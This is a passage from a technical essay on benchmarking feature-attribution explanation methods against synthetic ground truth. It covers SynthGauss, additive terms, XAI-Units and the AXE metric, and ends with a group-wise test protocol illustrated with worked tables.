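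The benchmark departs from the theorem's conditions in two further ways. First, SynthGauss features are independent within each group but not across the whole dataset, since a case with a value near 6 on one group's axis almost certainly has values near 0 on the other groups' axes. Second, the theorem applies only to the most accurate model possible, which would be right almost always because the labels are free of noise and the groups hardly overlap. But the neural network was wrong for nearly one test case in ten. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the guarantee does not cover imperfect models.

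A weaker version of the theorem holds for numerical outcomes. If a continuous model predicts a noise-free outcome perfectly throughout a group, it must equal a_k + β_k·x there, so its gradient is the group's effect vector. This is why the best predictor in the running example gives the right answer for the van at (2, 1, 3). But the result does not extend to models that are very accurate but imperfect, as the earlier example of a small ripple showed. A benchmark therefore has to measure whether the trained model learned the right effects.

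### The blame problem and additive terms

Rahnama's "blame problem", the doubt over whether the explanation or the model is at fault, arises even in tests without a ground truth. In one common test, the researcher blanks out the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes. Rahnama describes a model that still classified a picture as a bird after the bird's body had disappeared. The explanation may have marked the wrong pixels, or it may have been right and the model may have responded badly to an unfamiliar image.

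A model trained on simulated data may not have learned what the generator contains. Rahnama raises this objection to SynthGauss and adds that the masks can leave out features that a model has to use. In a plot of four groups with two features, one group's mask excludes the horizontal feature, although the nearest border between the two labels separates cases by that feature. Scoring x3 in the running example raises a similar question. A benchmark should therefore state whether its ground truth includes switching features.

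According to Rahnama, the only kind of evaluation that avoids the blame problem takes its ground truth from a simple model whose workings are visible. The logistic regression test in OpenXAI does this, but Rahnama objects that its ground truth is the same for every case and so suits a global explanation better than a local one. An earlier paper by Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues proposed using the model's *additive terms* instead. The log-odds of a logistic regression are a sum of products w_j·x_j, and each product is the true score of its feature. For a linear regression, the products add up to the prediction, apart from the constant.

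These terms are contributions measured from zero, so they are a better match for contributions than plain weights are. They have several limits:

- They depend on where the scale of a feature starts. Measuring temperature in kelvin instead of degrees Celsius adds 273 to every value. The model's predictions can stay the same, but the additive term for temperature becomes far larger.
- If all the active features of a case have a value of zero, so do their true scores, and cosine similarity is undefined.
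- Each type of model needs its own definition, and most neural networks have no such terms. Rahnama acknowledges that a method may explain simple models well and complex ones badly.

For a mixed population, the more serious limit is that the additive terms describe only the model. The pooled linear model's terms for the van are (3.2, 0.4, 0), so an explanation that ranks x1 first gets a perfect score. Because the method doesn't test whether the model is right, any error it finds must come from the explanation.

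Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, also reject using coefficients as the truth when evaluating LIME and SHAP. To put all scores on the same scale, they multiply the coefficients from LIME and MAPLE by the feature values and add back the average contribution that SHAP subtracts. For an additive model of Boston house prices, the cosine distance to the truth (one minus the cosine similarity) was 0.001 for SHAP, 0.652 for MAPLE and 0.709 for LIME. SHAP had the lowest error on all four real datasets, but it came last among the real methods in OpenXAI's test on SynthGauss data.

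SHAP's success here is nearly as automatic as the gradient's in OpenXAI. If a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, a feature's exact marginal Shapley value is its function's value minus that function's average. Adding the average back gives the feature's true contribution, so any remaining error comes from estimating the Shapley values.

When a model has a joint effect of two features but the explanation scores them separately, Carmichael and Scheirer compare the sum of the two scores with the joint effect. This is fair to methods that cannot report interactions, but it hides errors in how the explanation divides the total among the features, which are the errors that matter for groups. In the running example, x3 interacts with both x1 and x2, so all three features end up in one combined score. The van's Shapley values of 1.6, 1.2 and −0.8 add up to the correct total of 2 and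 would pass the test perfectly, even though they rank x1 first.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues pair artificial datasets with neural networks whose weights they set by hand instead of training. Each network therefore predicts its dataset perfectly, and its workings are known. Each pair isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function.

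One of these pairs has switching features: each numerical feature has a partner that is either 0 or 1, which determines which of two weights applies. Lee and colleagues give the example of a credit score in which the importance of salary depends on whether the client is old or young. A method that fails this test has misdescribed the network, because training error cannot have caused the failure.

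However, testing a network built by hand cannot reveal whether a network trained on mixed data would learn to distinguish the groups. The benchmark therefore also includes trained versions of its models. Comparing an explanation method's scores on the hand-built and trained versions would help separate errors in the explanation from errors in the model, if one also checks what the trained version learned.

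*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) criticises fixed ground truths more generally. A *Rashomon set* is a set of models that predict about equally well but may work differently inside. A benchmark that compares explanations of all these models with the same ground truth rewards methods that give every model the same explanation and so hide differences a user may need to see.

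They also show that rankings can miss differences between models. Suppose one linear model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, and another has 0.5 and 0.3. Each ranks the first feature above the second and gives both a positive sign, so all six agreement metrics give any explanation the same score against either model. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance would distinguish them.

Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a metric that needs no ground truth. For each case, it takes the top few features in the explanation, finds the cases with the most similar values of those features, and uses the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the case. An explanation counts as good if the guesses are usually right. In their tests, AXE always detected explanations that an adversary had manipulated to hide a model's use of a protected attribute.

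When groups differ, AXE can score correct explanations much lower for the smaller group. Suppose an accurate model for the running example predicts only whether heater use is above or below average, and AXE uses one feature and five neighbours. For trucks, the correct explanation is x1. About 90% of a truck's neighbours in x1 have the same prediction as the truck, so the majority is right about 99% of the time. For vans, the smaller group, the correct explanation is x2, but most of a van's neighbours in x2 are trucks, whose predictions do not depend on x2. Only about 60% of the neighbours have the same prediction as the van, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. This is still better than the 50% that the wrong explanation would score for vans. If the groups are known, choosing neighbours only from the case's own group would fix this problem.

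The argument against fixed ground truths applies only to tests of how well an explanation describes a model. If the explanations of two models differ for the same van, they cannot both be correct about the van. A benchmark can test both how well an explanation describes the model and how well it describes the van if it keeps the two comparisons separate.

### A test protocol

The test below does this by measuring the model and the explanation separately.

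1. **Generate the data.** Choose the group shares, feature distributions and effect vectors, and store each case's group and effect vector. Add noise and a few irrelevant features. Include a control population in which all groups have the same effect vector, to check that the method does not find differences where there are none.
2. **Train the model without the stored information.** Measure its prediction error in each group on new cases.
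3. **Measure the model's own effects.** For a smooth model, use the gradient. For a tree model, calculate the average slope over a small distance that covers several steps.
4. **Compute three agreement scores for each case.** Compare the model's effects with the true effect vector, the explanation with the model's effects, and the explanation with the true effect vector. If the explanation consists of contributions, convert the true and the model's effects into contributions from the same baseline first.
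5. **Report every score by group.** Give top-feature agreement and cosine similarity, and add Euclidean distance if the size of effects matters. Leave switching features out of these scores and report them separately.

The cosine similarities for the van at (2, 1, 3) show why all three comparisons are needed. The Shapley values use the whole fleet as the reference population, and the surrogate in the third row has an effective width of 6.

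| | Model and truth | Explanation and model | Explanation and truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled linear model, gradient | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Accurate model, gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accurate model, wide surrogate | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Accurate model, Shapley values | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Pooled linear model, fixed answer (0, 2, 0) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

(For simplicity, the third and fourth rows include x3. The contributions within group B are also (0, 2, 0), so the same truth applies to the Shapley values.)

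In the top row, the model needs replacing. The remedy in the third row is a narrower neighbourhood, and in the fourth it is a different reference population. The last row describes a method that ignores the model and returns the same answer for every van. It agrees perfectly with the truth but would be useless for auditing the pooled model.

The test should cover populations of varying difficulty. The most important setting to vary is how well the recorded features separate the groups, because this limits what can be learned from even the best predictor. The table shows how often the larger coefficient in the best predictor's gradient is on the correct feature (x1 or x2), for different distances between the groups' average x3.

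| Distance between the groups in x3 | Trucks | Vans | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the running example) | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| 2 | 95% | 62% | 89% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A method that gets 62% of vans right at a distance of 2 has therefore done as well as the best predictor allows, but the same score at a distance of 6 would indicate a serious fault. Overlap depends on the distance divided by the standard deviation within each group, so a distance of 6 with a standard deviation of 3 gives the same limits as a distance of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.

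The group shares should vary too. If the distance is 2 and the share of vans falls from 20% to 5%, the limit for vans falls from 62% to about 32%, but the limit for all cases rises from 89% to 96%. A benchmark that doesn't report results for each group separately would therefore show an improvement.

Small groups also need enough test cases. If 5% of trips are by van, a random sample of 200 trips contains only about ten van trips, and an agreement of 60% among them has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Since the data are artificial, the analyst can generate 1,000 test cases for each group and weight them by the group shares only when calculating the overall average. The training data should keep the real shares, because a shortage of van trips is one of the difficulties under test. Repeating the whole procedure with new training data shows how much the scores vary by chance.

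Finally, normally distributed, independent features are easier to handle than most real ones. An analyst with real trip records can keep the recorded features, assign the trips to groups and simulate only the outcome from chosen effect vectors. The leukaemia study described earlier did something similar with real gene activity and a simulated drug response. This preserves the correlations and gaps in the company's data, and the analyst still knows the correct answer for every trip.
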